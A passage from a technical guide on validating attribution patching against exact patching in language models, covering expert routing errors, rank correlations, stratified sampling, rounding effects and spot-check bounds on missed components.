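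Expert switching may account for more than 7% to 9% of the effects. Fixing the selections raised some individual effects and lowered others, by an average of 0.0583 on Qwen3.6, which is more than half the average effect. This average change is close to the original error of 0.0553, and the two figures are also close on Gemma4 (0.1233 and 0.1215). The five-step method seems to have estimated very accurately what the effects would be without switching, but missed almost all of what switching added.

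Plain attribution patching also has ordinary curvature errors, which fixing the selections wouldn't remove. With selections free, its average error on these combinations was 0.0687 on Qwen3.6 and 0.1741 on Gemma4, somewhat above the five-step method's. Fixing the selections would change the exact effects but not the attribution patching scores, because the gradient at the clean run is already computed with the selection held constant.

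Xu and colleagues also built a predictor that estimates which experts later layers will switch to and adds the effect of those switches to a one-step second-order estimate. It found 79.2% of the top five on Qwen3.6 and 83.3% on Gemma4. This was 15.8 percentage points better than the five-step method on Qwen3.6, with a standard error of 6.5, but the 5.0-point improvement on Gemma4 was barely larger than its standard error of 4.5. The predictor is not yet practical as a search tool, because it took at least 112 seconds for one question on Qwen3.6, while running all 32 combinations exactly took 2.3 seconds. It is useful as a second piece of evidence about the cause, since adding an estimate of the switching reduced the average error by 45% on Qwen3.6 and 41% on Gemma4.

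Numerical precision may be another cause. The main experiments used 32-bit numbers, but analysts often run large models in 16-bit to save memory. On the 56 questions from one benchmark, the five-step method's error on Qwen3.6 was 0.0626 in 32-bit and 0.1281 in earlier 16-bit runs. The predictor's advantage on those questions was 60% in 32-bit and 6% in 16-bit. Other details of the earlier runs may have differed, so precision may not explain the whole gap. Repeating a small set of measurements at higher precision is an easy controlled test.

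It is uncertain how far the main result extends, because the study tested only two models and only swapped whole experts, in three layers. These swaps changed the expert selection in at least one other layer in 91.5% of the combinations on Qwen3.6 and 83.5% on Gemma4. Patching an attention head with its corrupted activation would also change the input to later routers, so the same problem could arise, but the disturbance might be smaller and cause fewer switches.

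In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) also froze the router, but used integrated gradients to score the input words of OLMoE-1B-7B, a smaller mixture-of-experts model. These scores should add up to the difference between the model's output on the real input and on a blank one. When the router chose experts afresh at every point on the path from the blank input to the real one, the median gap between the sum of the scores and that difference was 56% with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. With the selections fixed, it was 37% with 50 steps and 17% with 200. Fixing the selections reduced the gap on 57 of 60 questions at 200 steps, so the router was again a major cause. A good deal of error remained, possibly because the path from a blank input is much longer than the path between two experts.

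If fixed expert selections make the scores so accurate, an analyst can legitimately leave them fixed for the whole search, but the measured effects are then conditional on the routing that the model chose. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) measures and describes expert effects this way. Under this definition, a component that matters mainly because it makes a later layer pick different experts could have no effect at all. The certificate would have to state that the exact effects assume fixed routing.

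### When two gradient methods agree

Exact patching is a safer check on attribution patching than a more elaborate gradient method, which saves compute but can miss the same effect. In the three-expert example, the exact effect is −0.60, but attribution patching gives 0, and the more elaborate method gives about −0.02 with either five or twenty derivative steps. An analyst who saw only the gradient results would probably conclude that the estimate had settled and that the effect was negligible.

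Something similar happened in the real models. On eight combinations per question, increasing the number of steps from five to twenty changed the average error from 0.05692 to 0.05691 on Qwen3.6 and from 0.11515 to 0.11344 on Gemma4. Xu and colleagues reported the errors, not how closely the five-step and twenty-step predictions matched, but their proof implies that the predictions converge as the number of steps grows, though not necessarily to the right value.

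Models without experts can show the same pattern. On the factual recall task in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, the large errors that remained after five steps were almost the same with integrated gradients, differing by at most half a percentage point on the three models tested with both. The cause is still unknown, so this task is a good candidate for a freeze test. The test could freeze the attention weights. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that patching a whole state kept 90% of its effect when they did this, so the freeze might well preserve the exact effects.

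Agreement between gradient methods is no substitute for exact patching, because the methods miss some of the same effects. But if two methods give very different scores for a component, at least one of them is wrong, so the component is worth patching exactly.

### State-space, hybrid and diffusion models

A search found no comparable tests on state-space, hybrid or diffusion language models, although one may exist. Researchers have used both gradient scores and exact interventions on these architectures, and their work suggests which mechanisms to freeze.

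State-space models such as Mamba read text in order and keep a running summary of fixed size, called the state. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, scored the connections between layers of a small Mamba model with a gradient method and displayed exact effects alongside. At each word $t$, Mamba updates its state $h$ and produces an output $y$ by

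$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t + D x_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the input and $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ themselves depend on the input. They control how much of the old state survives, what enters it and what the layer reads out. If the analyst fixes all three at their clean values, the output becomes a linear function of the inputs, and a gradient describes a linear function exactly. If the disagreement disappears, this dependence on the input was the cause. If it remains, the cause is more likely to be somewhere else, such as the gates or activation functions around the state.

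Hybrid models combine layers of this general kind with a few ordinary attention layers. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, studied how such models look up a word in a short dictionary in the prompt. In Qwen3.5-9B, one block of recurrent layers determines the query that a later attention layer uses. Removing that block cut the attention on the correct entry from 0.83 to 0.06. These attention weights are an obvious mechanism to freeze, because a linear estimate is most likely to fail when changes are this large.

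Masked diffusion models start with hidden words and fill them in over several steps, in an order the model can choose. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) used integrated gradients to score connections in two of these models. *Induction in Both Directions* (Catruna and Radoi, 2026) removed attention heads one at a time from small diffusion models. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) restored internal states one at a time in the larger LLaDA-8B.

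Nguyen's results hint that the order in which a diffusion model fills in tokens may be worth freezing. Steerling-8B, a masked diffusion model, had that order fixed in advance, and its gap in integrated gradients fell from 26% with 128 steps to 18% with 256, as expected when there are no jumps. But comparing it with OLMoE can't isolate the effect of the order, because the two models differ in many other ways. A proper test would use one diffusion model and compare the errors when the order can respond to a patch and when it can't.

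### Exhaustive checks on a smaller model

An analyst can also take a small model from the same family as the new architecture and patch every component exactly. For a model with 2,000 components, testing 500 prompt pairs would take a million runs, or just under three hours at 100 runs a second. The analyst would then know every component that attribution patching missed in that model, without sampling. This is a good way to find mistakes in the code and the kinds of component that get bad scores. It can also supply cases for a freeze test.

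Some error patterns carry over between model sizes, such as the median errors for neurons in the two sizes of Pythia. But attribution patching agreed less with exact patching in Qwen2-7B than in Qwen2-0.5B, and the exact effects can also change with size.

In an unusually direct example of this change, Zeng and colleagues found the blocks that direct the dictionary lookup in six Qwen3.5 models, removed those blocks, and measured how often each model still answered correctly.

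| Model | Blocks directing the lookup | Accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 1 | 6% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1 | 41% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1 | 94% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1 | 92% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 5 | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 3 | 34% |

An exhaustive check on the smallest model would find one block on which the whole behaviour depends. In the two largest models, the researchers could not redirect the lookup by replacing any single block's output with one from another prompt. They had to replace the outputs of several blocks together.

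Measuring accuracy exaggerates the contrast, because removal roughly halved the 9B model's preference for the right answer even on prompts where its accuracy didn't drop. Zeng and colleagues show that the large model can have a different set of important components, with more redundancy, and redundancy is one reason attribution patching and exact interventions disagree. But the study used only exact interventions, so it doesn't show whether attribution patching gets worse as models get larger.

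The small model may also lack the suspect mechanism. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B chooses between experts, but the five Qwen3.5 models up to 27B have none. Attribution patching could therefore agree with exact patching on every component of the 0.8B model and still fail on the 35B model whenever a patch made a later layer switch experts. A bad result on the small model is a reason to look for the same problem in the large one. Even after a good result, the analyst has to patch components in the large model itself to get the number of missed components for its certificate.

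## Correlation between cheap and exact scores

An analyst who has exactly patched some of a new model's components can compare those exact effects with the attribution patching scores. Researchers often summarise the agreement as a correlation coefficient, but the coefficient is hard to interpret. It can be close to 1 when attribution patching has missed the most important component in the model, and it can be close to 0.3 when attribution patching has ranked every important component in the correct order.

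### Pearson, Spearman and Kendall

Pearson's coefficient measures how close the points lie to a straight line when the scores $g_i$ are plotted against the exact effects $\Delta_i$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (g_i - \bar g)(\Delta_i - \bar\Delta)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (g_i - \bar g)^2 \, \sum_i (\Delta_i - \bar\Delta)^2}}.$$

Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's coefficient calculated on ranks. If there are $n$ components and no ties, and $d_i$ is the difference between component $i$'s two ranks, it simplifies to

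$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Kendall's coefficient, $\tau$, is the share of all pairs of components that the two methods put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders.

Five components are enough to show how far the three can diverge:

| Component | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact effect | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Attribution patching score | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

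Pearson's coefficient is 0.96, Spearman's is 0 and Kendall's is −0.2. Pearson's is high almost entirely because attribution patching correctly scored A far above the rest. Spearman's and Kendall's are low because it ranked the other four in exactly the reverse order, but that error wouldn't matter to someone looking for components with effects above 1.

A few extreme components can determine Pearson's coefficient in real data too. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, compares exact effects with each component's direct contribution to the reward. This measure also takes little compute, but it differs from attribution patching. For one prompt pair with 64 components, Pearson's coefficient was 0.42 and Spearman's was only 0.125.

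Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients use only the order of the components, so swapping the 1st and 2nd has the same effect as swapping the 901st and 902nd. Spearman's penalty grows faster with the length of a move. If one component drops $k$ places and the others keep their order, Kendall's coefficient counts $k$ reversed pairs, while the sum in Spearman's formula grows by $k^2 + k$. Kendall's coefficient also tends to be lower for the same data, so the range of 0.35 to 0.72 in *When Attribution Patching Lies* would probably be higher in Spearman coefficients.

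All three correlations would be exactly 1 even if every score were a hundredth of the exact effect. A high correlation is therefore no evidence that the scores have the right size, but this doesn't matter if the analyst only uses them to rank components.

The search in the running example ranks components by absolute value, so the analyst should calculate the correlation coefficient from absolute scores. Calculating it from signed scores is also useful. If the absolute scores agree well but the signed ones don't, attribution patching is finding the right components but getting the direction of their effects wrong.

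### Two misleading coefficients

Suppose a model has 1,000 components, and attribution patching ranks them perfectly except that it puts the most important one 500th. That component's rank is off by 499, and the 499 components that it should have beaten each move up one place. The sum of squared differences is $499^2 + 499 = 249{,}500$, so

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 249{,}500}{1{,}000 \times 999{,}999} = 0.9985.$$

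Kendall's coefficient is 0.998. Even if attribution patching had ranked this component last, Spearman's coefficient would still be 0.994. If attribution patching swapped the top ten components with those ranked 501st to 510th, Spearman's coefficient would be 0.97, but an analyst who ran exact patching on its 100 highest-ranked components would find none of the ten most important ones.

In a milder case from GPT-2 small, attribution patching ranked the head that detects repeated names 27th instead of 7th. If that had been the only mistake among the 144 heads, Spearman's coefficient would still have been 0.999.

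The opposite problem arises when attribution patching ranks the top 100 components perfectly and the other 900 in random order. When $m$ components are shuffled, their squared rank differences sum to $m(m^2-1)/6$ on average, which is about 121.5 million here. Spearman's coefficient falls to about 0.27 and Kendall's to about 0.19, although a search would find all of the top 100. In general, shuffling a fraction $f$ of a long list lowers Spearman's coefficient to about $1 - f^3$ if the shuffled components are adjacent in the ranking, whether at the bottom or in the middle, where near-zero effects often fall in a signed ranking.

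Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, found a similar pattern in Llama-3.1-70B, which has 5,120 attention heads. They compared attribution patching with exact patching on a task where the model completes abstract patterns. Pearson's coefficient was 0.983, but Spearman's was only 0.60. The two methods still agreed on 19 of the top 20 heads, 45 of the top 50 and about 91% of the top 150. By the formula above, ranking about a quarter of the heads perfectly and the rest at random would give a Spearman coefficient of 0.60.

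Pinier and colleagues wanted to find only the most important heads, so the result supports their decision to use attribution patching on Llama-3.1-70B. They then used it on 16 other models without repeating the comparison, and they acknowledge that checking one model doesn't establish the method's accuracy on the others.

### Sampling within bands

Analysts usually can't patch every component exactly, so they have to estimate the correlation from a sample. The simplest way is to draw components at random from the whole model. In the running example, a random sample of 500 from the 40,000 components would include only two or three of the top 200 by attribution score and about 22 of the next 1,800. These top 2,000 components probably have the largest effects and errors. On GPT-2, Zhang and colleagues found that four components accounted for 80% of attribution patching's error, and a small random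 sample could easily miss all four.

It is therefore better to divide the components into bands by the size of their attribution score and draw at random within each band:

| Rank by attribution score | Components | Exactly patched | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–200 | 200 | 200 | 1 |
| 201–2,000 | 1,800 | 100 | 18 |
| 2,001–10,000 | 8,000 | 100 | 80 |
| 10,001–40,000 | 30,000 | 100 | 300 |

The first band is the verified list, so the analyst has already patched it. Patching the other 300 components on the 500 prompt pairs takes 150,000 runs, or about two hours.

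Each patched component's weight is the number of components in the model that it represents. For Pearson's coefficient, the analyst multiplies each component's term in every sum by its weight, and uses weighted averages for $\bar g$ and $\bar\Delta$. For Spearman's, the analyst estimates each component's rank by exact effect in the whole model. The estimate is the total weight of the sampled components with larger effects, plus half the combined weight of the component and any tied with it. The ranks by attribution score don't need to be estimated, because every component has a score. Applying the weighted Pearson formula to the two sets of ranks then gives Spearman's coefficient.

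Leaving out the weights can change the result greatly. In the model where attribution patching ranks the top 100 components perfectly and orders the other 900 at random, an analyst who exactly patches the top 100 and a random 100 of the rest will get an unweighted Spearman coefficient of about 0.88. Giving each top component a weight of 1 and each of the random 100 a weight of 9 lowers the coefficient to about 0.27, the correct value for the whole model. If the analyst patches only the top 100, the coefficient will be exactly 1.

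Restricting the sample to high-scoring components can also make the correlation look too low. Suppose the exact effects and the scores follow a bivariate normal distribution, with a Pearson coefficient of 0.90 across all 40,000 components. Among the 200 with the highest scores, the coefficient would be only about 0.52, because their scores are fairly similar and the errors are large compared with the differences between them. Real effects are usually more uneven than a normal distribution, so the size of the drop would be different.

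More seriously, a sample of high-scoring components leaves out any component that attribution patching wrongly scored low. In the example where the most important component ranked 500th, exactly patching the top 100 by attribution score would give a perfect Spearman coefficient. The verified list alone is therefore a poor basis for a correlation, even though its exact effects are already available.

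### Rounding errors and near-zero effects

Exact effects contain some numerical error, especially when the model runs in 16-bit precision. In bf16, a common 16-bit format, a logit between 16 and 32 can only be a multiple of 0.125. If a patch changes a logit of 20 by 0.01, the measured change will usually be 0 and occasionally 0.125.

*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) measured these errors on one model. The smallest change in a logit was 8 times as large in bf16 as in fp16, another 16-bit format, and 8,192 times as large in fp16 as in the 32-bit format fp32. The typical error in bf16 was about 1.3 times the smallest change, or roughly 0.17 for a logit of 20. Averaging over 500 prompt pairs would reduce an error of this size to roughly 0.01. That is too small to matter for a component with an effect of 1, but it could put thousands of components with effects below 0.01 in a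 nearly random order. Spearman's coefficient might then be as low as 0.27 even if every attribution patching score were perfect. Using too few prompts has a similar result.

Rounding errors can be much worse in models with very large logits. Pythia-70M produces logits near 1,000, where neighbouring bf16 numbers are several units apart. *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that this spacing is enough to lose the order of the candidate words, and that the model's average prediction error rose from 4.55 to 6.68 nats in bf16.

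Rounding also creates ties. In the measurements on bf16 and fp16, about half of the errors were exactly zero because they were smaller than one step. Suppose that attribution patching makes no mistakes, but the exact effects of the bottom 900 of a model's 1,000 components all round to zero. Most software gives tied components their average rank, so it would report a Spearman coefficient of 0.52. *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations* (Pohle, Wermuth and Weiß, 2025) recommends Goodman and Kruskal's gamma for data with ties. This variant of Kendall's coefficient leaves out tied pairs, so it would be 1 in this example.

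To find out how much numerical error matters, the analyst can measure the exact effects of the same components at two different batch sizes (the number of prompts processed together) and correlate the results. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) describes tests in which each batch size gave an independent set of rounding errors in bf16. If the two sets of exact effects have a Pearson correlation of 0.81, even perfect attribution scores would have a correlation of only about $\sqrt{0.81} = 0.90$ with either set, so a result of 0.88 would be about as good as the measurements allow. Rerunning a few hundred components in fp32 would remove most of the error. In the paper's tests, changing the batch size did not change a prompt's fp32 results on the Llama and Qwen models.

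### A confidence interval for Spearman's coefficient

A coefficient from a sample needs an interval. Bonett and Wright (2000), in *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations*, proposed a formula that needs only the coefficient $\hat\rho$ and the number of components $n$. It first converts the coefficient to a scale where its sampling errors are closer to a bell curve, adds and subtracts a margin there, and then converts back. The 95% interval is

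$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}\hat\rho \;\pm\; 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1+\hat\rho^2/2}{n-3}}\right).$$

Suppose 200 randomly chosen components give a coefficient of 0.90, which is 1.472 on the converted scale. The standard error is $\sqrt{1.405/197} = 0.0845$, so the margin is 0.166 and the limits are 1.307 and 1.638. Converting these limits back gives an interval of about 0.86 to 0.93.

In 20,000 simulated samples with these values, Bonett and Wright found that the interval contained the true coefficient 95.6% of the time, compared with 92.1% for an older formula. They also calculated how many observations are needed for an interval of a given width. For a 95% interval 0.1 wide, the analyst would need 86 components if the coefficient were about 0.90, 269 if it were 0.80 and 975 if it were 0.50, so poor agreement takes much more computation to measure precisely.

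Bonett and Wright designed the formula for coefficients below 0.95 and for data that become bivariate normal when each scale is stretched or squeezed. Uneven effects aren't a problem, because stretching a scale doesn't change the ranks. But in a model where the two sets of scores agree closely on the large effects and order the small ones randomly relative to each other, no stretching would produce a bivariate normal distribution. Pohle and colleagues cite earlier work showing that approximations of this kind can be inaccurate. They derive a variance estimate that doesn't assume a particular distribution, and provide an R package that calculates it.

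Neither interval suits the banded sample, because both assume that every component had the same chance of selection. A simple alternative is the bootstrap. The analyst draws a new sample from the measured components in each band, with replacement, recalculates the weighted coefficient, repeats this a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results. The first band needs no resampling, because the analyst has patched all of it. A common rule of thumb gives the effective sample size as $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$. By this rule, the 500 components in the banded sample would estimate the overall coefficient about as precisely as 165 drawn at random from the whole model. The analyst accepts this loss of precision to learn more about the high-scoring bands.

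If an analyst picks a few layers at random and patches every component in them, the sample may contain less information than its size suggests, because components in the same layer may have similar errors. *Between- and Within-Cluster Spearman Rank Correlations* (2024) gives an estimate and interval for grouped data. Both allow for weights, and an R package computes them.

A narrow interval is weak evidence that no important components were missed. If 40 of the 40,000 components were important but had low attribution scores, a random sample of 200 would have about an 82% chance of containing none of them, in which case they would not affect the interval of 0.86 to 0.93.

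### Comparisons on language models

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023), one of the earliest comparisons, found a weak correlation between approximate and exact scores. It applied attribution patching to edges, the connections between components, in a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The square of Pearson's coefficient, $R^2$, was 0.27, so the coefficient was about 0.52.

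The line that best fitted Syed and colleagues' data had a slope of 0.531. Random errors alone could have produced a slope this low, although Syed and colleagues took it as a sign that attribution patching made effects look about twice as large as they were. The slope of an ordinary best-fit line equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads. The correlation was 0.52, so the exact effects and the attribution scores were spread out almost equally. Syed and colleagues have better evidence of overestimation for a handful of outlying edges. When they moved each one gradually from its clean value to its corrupted value, the effect levelled off along the way.

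Despite the weak correlation, attribution patching did better overall than ACDC, an older method that uses exact patching, at recovering circuits that researchers had already worked out by hand. It had the best results on two of three tasks. Those circuits may contain mistakes, but the result is another reason not to reject attribution patching because of a low correlation alone.

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, made a broader comparison, covering eight language models. They used 100 name-completion prompt pairs, with the logit difference as the metric, and patched the residual stream, the outputs of attention layers and the outputs of feedforward layers. The Pearson coefficients between attribution patching and exact patching were:

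| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | Feedforward outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.753 | 0.979 | 0.195 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.671 | 0.961 | 0.551 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.740 | 0.461 | 0.006 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.728 | 0.981 | 0.507 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.695 | 0.879 | 0.501 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.684 | 0.933 | 0.717 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.230 | 0.395 | 0.471 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.391 | 0.942 | 0.910 |

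The correlation varies as much between component types as between models. In GPT-2 small, it was nearly perfect for attention outputs but very weak for feedforward outputs.

Larger models didn't always have lower coefficients, but for attention outputs the coefficient fell with size in all three families where Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested more than one size. From Qwen2-0.5B to Qwen2-7B, the coefficients for all three component types fell, including a drop from 0.933 to 0.395 for attention outputs.

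These are all Pearson coefficients, so a few components could cause some of the lowest ones. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues single out the first feedforward layer of GPT-2 small as unreliable for attribution patching. If that layer has a large exact effect and an inaccurate score, it could pull the coefficient down to 0.195 even if the scores for the other eleven layers are accurate. We can't tell from the table, because it has no rank correlations.

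The study mainly tested relevance patching (RelP), a replacement for attribution patching. RelP takes about as much computation but changes the rules of the backward pass, for example by treating the scaling factor in each normalisation step as a constant. For feedforward outputs, it raised the correlation coefficient from 0.195 to 0.992 in GPT-2 small and from 0.006 to 0.956 in GPT-2 large. Both methods were compared with the same exact effects, so the low coefficients must have come from attribution patching itself rather than from imprecision in the exact effects.

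That argument doesn't work for Qwen2-7B, where RelP's coefficients were only 0.549, 0.569 and 0.622. Both methods may have missed something about this model, or rounding errors in the exact effects may have lowered both sets of coefficients. Measuring the exact effects twice would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Comparisons on two robot-control models

Wulff and Cangelosi found the sharpest contrast between two models, GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. The corrupted prompts changed only the instruction, for example by substituting a synonym, swapping "left" and "right" or deleting the text. The metric was the error in the predicted movement.

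| Model | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 0.089 | 0.097 |
| π0.5, without direction changes | 0.097 | 0.251 |

Instructions with the direction reversed caused some of the worst disagreement in π0.5. In four layers, attribution patching gave scores between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the exact effects ranged from about −0.05 to −0.35. The scores had the wrong sign and were at least 38 times too small in magnitude. Shrinking all the scores by the same factor wouldn't change the correlation, but reversing the sign of some lowers it. The reversed signs can't fully explain the low correlation, though, because leaving out the direction changes raised Spearman's coefficient only to 0.251 and hardly changed Pearson's.

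The study has several weaknesses as a test of attribution patching. Wulff and Cangelosi exactly patched only some of the layers. The published p-values imply that the correlation coefficients were computed from 63 points for π0.5 and 98 for GR00T, which would fit seven kinds of corruption at each of nine layers in π0.5 and fourteen in GR00T. If so, leaving out the direction changes would remove nine of the π0.5 points, and the remaining 54 match the number implied by the p-values in the third row.

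Points from the same layer aren't independent, so the effective sample sizes are smaller than 63 and 98. Under the most pessimistic assumption, that each layer counts as a single point, Bonett and Wright's formula gives a Spearman interval of roughly −0.61 to 0.72 for π0.5 and 0.89 to 0.99 for GR00T. The formula is unreliable for such small samples, and 0.972 is above its intended range, but the intervals don't come close to overlapping. The difference between the models is therefore probably real, although the coefficient for π0.5 could be much higher than 0.097.

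Wulff and Cangelosi also used the attribution patching results to help choose which layers to patch exactly. If they favoured layers with high scores, this could have lowered the correlation by narrowing the range of scores, or raised it by leaving out layers that attribution patching had missed. The published coefficients cover only the chosen layers and may not hold for the rest.

Even if the difference is real, its cause is unclear. GR00T reads the instruction through separate cross-attention layers, while in π0.5 the part that generates movements shares its attention with the part that reads the instruction. This could explain the result, but the two models also have different underlying vision-language models and training histories. Rounding errors may have differed too, because Wulff and Cangelosi ran each model at its released precision, which may have varied between components, but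 rounding is unlikely to explain exact effects as large as −0.35. Wulff and Cangelosi treat it as a hypothesis that a model's architecture affects its response to language.

Patching every layer would have removed the selection problem with modest extra compute. GR00T's movement generator has 32 layers, so testing all of them under seven kinds of corruption would have given 224 points and required about 2.3 times the study's 98 exact patches.

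## Top-k recall and random spot-checks for missed components

Recall is the share of the important components that a search found, and a correlation coefficient doesn't measure it. Recall is hard to measure on a new model because calculating it exactly requires the exact effect of every component the search left out. Random spot-checks of those components can put an upper bound on how many important ones the search missed, but a tight bound takes a lot of computation.

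### Three ways to score a search

Let $T_k$ be the $k$ components with the largest exact effects and $S_k$ the $k$ with the largest attribution scores, both by absolute value. Top-k recall is the share of the first set that also appears in the second:

$$R_k = \frac{|S_k \cap T_k|}{k}.$$

Recall above a threshold $\theta$ uses the size of the effects instead of their rank. If $V$ is the set of components that the search selected, then

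$$R_\theta = \frac{|\{i \in V : |\Delta_i| \ge \theta\}|}{|\{i : |\Delta_i| \ge \theta\}|}.$$

Captured effect mass adds up the exact effects of the selected components and divides by the largest total that any $k$ components could have given:

$$\text{mass}_k = \frac{\sum_{i \in S_k} |\Delta_i|}{\sum_{i \in T_k} |\Delta_i|}.$$

These measures can disagree badly when several components near rank $k$ have almost the same effect. Suppose a model's eight largest exact effects are 2.00, 1.50, 0.52, 0.51, 0.50, 0.49, 0.48 and 0.47, for components A to H. Two methods each select five components:

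| Selected | Top-5 recall | Recall above 1.0 | Captured effect mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, F, G, H | 40% | 100% | 98% |
| B, C, D, E, F | 80% | 50% | 70% |

The second method has twice the top-5 recall of the first, although it missed the most important component in the model. The first method only went wrong by picking F, G and H instead of C, D and E, whose effects are at most 0.05 larger. Rounding alone can cause errors of about 0.01 in the exact effects, which might put F above E if they were measured again. The first method's top-5 recall would then rise from 40% to 60%, although its selection hadn't changed.

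A threshold can have the same problem if it falls in the middle of a cluster. With a threshold of 0.50, the first method's recall would be 40% again. The analyst has to fix the threshold before seeing the exact effects, so they can't move it into a gap afterwards. But they can report how many measured components lie close to it.

Xu and colleagues reported effect mass alongside top-5 recall, to give credit for near-equal alternatives. In their tests on mixture-of-experts models, attribution patching found 54% of the top five expert combinations on Qwen3.6 but captured 79% of the effect mass. On Gemma4, it found 62.5% and captured 85%. So some of its wrong choices had effects nearly as large as those of the combinations it missed. But effect mass can overstate a method's accuracy, because even random choices capture some of it. If all 32 combinations had equal effects, any five would score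 100%.

These measures don't necessarily improve when the average error falls. Zhang and colleagues reduced the average error of neuron scores in Gemma-2-9B by 17% to 26%, compared with spending the same computing time on exact patching of the highest-scoring neurons. Recall of the ten largest effects was nearly perfect with both methods. The correction improved the estimates for thousands of neurons that are irrelevant to a search for the top ten.

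Recall above a threshold is the most useful of the three measures for a certificate about missed components, because it matches the definition of an important component and the number of important components on the verified list is already known.

### The cost of verified recall

Top-k recall compares lists of equal length, but an analyst who wants the ten most important components can verify 200. What matters then is how far down the list the search has to go. Kramár and colleagues built their 2024 comparison on this quantity, which they called the cost of verified recall. Let $r_j$ be the rank by attribution score of the component with the $j$-th largest exact effect. On a single prompt pair, finding all of the top $K$ costs

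$$C(K) = C_{\text{est}} + \max_{j \le K} r_j$$

runs, where $C_{\text{est}}$ is the cost of computing the scores. With perfect scores, the second term would be $K$.

One badly ranked component can determine how many exact patches it takes to find all the important ones. Suppose the ten most important components have attribution ranks of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 12 and 4,000. Patching in rank order finds nine of them within 12 exact patches but takes 4,000 to find all ten.

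Kramár and colleagues saw a gap of this kind in Pythia-12B. They compared the compute needed to find all of the top $K$ components with the compute needed to find 90% of them, and found that AtP* had ranked only a small minority much too low. This is reassuring for someone who wants a rough picture of the mechanism, but less helpful for someone who needs to find every important component, because random checks are also unlikely to find a small minority.

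In tests on four Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching needed much less compute than the other methods tested, which included patching components in random order and patching them in groups. AtP* needed even less. Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective on two unrelated pieces of text than on carefully matched prompts, so its success didn't depend on close matching.

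They also condensed each cost curve into one number, the weighted geometric mean of its ratios to the cost of a perfect ranking, where the ratio for the top $K$ has weight $1/K$. In the example with the component ranked 4,000th, this number is only about 1.25 if we leave out the compute for the scores, because the bad rank affects only the last ratio. If the most important component had been ranked 4,000th instead, the number would have been about 1,600. The number can therefore look good even when almost any search would miss an important component, as long as that component isn't among the very largest.

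These results are for one family of standard transformers. To calculate them, Kramár and colleagues needed the exact effect of every component, which is impractical to compute on a large new model. They worked mostly with single prompt pairs, partly because computing those effects took so much compute.

### Why the verified list can't supply its own recall

In the running example, the verified list contains 60 important components. If the remainder contains $M$ more, the recall of the search is

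$$\frac{60}{60 + M}.$$

The analyst knows the 60 exactly but has no measurement of $M$, and $M$ can't be inferred from the components on the list. For example, if the last 50 all have tiny exact effects, this shows that components with scores like those are rarely important. It doesn't show that the search has found every important component, because one with a saturated gradient can have a large effect and a score near zero.

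Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that without further assumptions, no analysis of the list alone can rule out that every excluded item is relevant. They compare two cases that are identical on the selected items, one where no excluded item is relevant and one where all of them are. Anyone who examines only the selected items sees the same data in both cases, so they have to report the same upper limit on the number of missed items. That limit is valid in the second case only if it allows for every excluded item being relevant. In the running example, it would be 39,800 missed components.

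The analyst therefore has to patch some of the remaining components and should choose them at random, because the next 3,000 by attribution score would reveal little about the 36,800 below them.

### What a clean spot-check rules out

Suppose the remainder has $N$ components, $m$ of them important, and the analyst draws $n$ at random without drawing any twice. The chance that the first draw isn't important is $(N-m)/N$. If it isn't, the chance for the second is $(N-m-1)/(N-1)$, and so on. Multiplying all $n$ of these gives the chance of finding nothing:

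$$P_0(m) = \frac{\binom{N-m}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}} \approx \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)^m.$$

The approximation on the right assumes that each of the $m$ missed components independently has an $n/N$ chance of being drawn, so the probability of drawing none of them is $(1 - n/N)^m$. The exact formula comes from the hypergeometric distribution, which describes sampling without replacement.

With 3,000 spot-checks of the 39,800 components, the chance of finding no missing components is 5.1% if 38 are missing and 4.7% if 39 are. A clean result therefore rules out 39 or more missing components at 95% confidence, so *m* in the certificate is 38 and the recall is at least 60/98, or 61%.

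The 95% means that if more than 38 components had been missed, fewer than 5% of random draws would include none of them. It isn't the probability that 38 or fewer were missed, which would also depend on how many the analyst expected beforehand.

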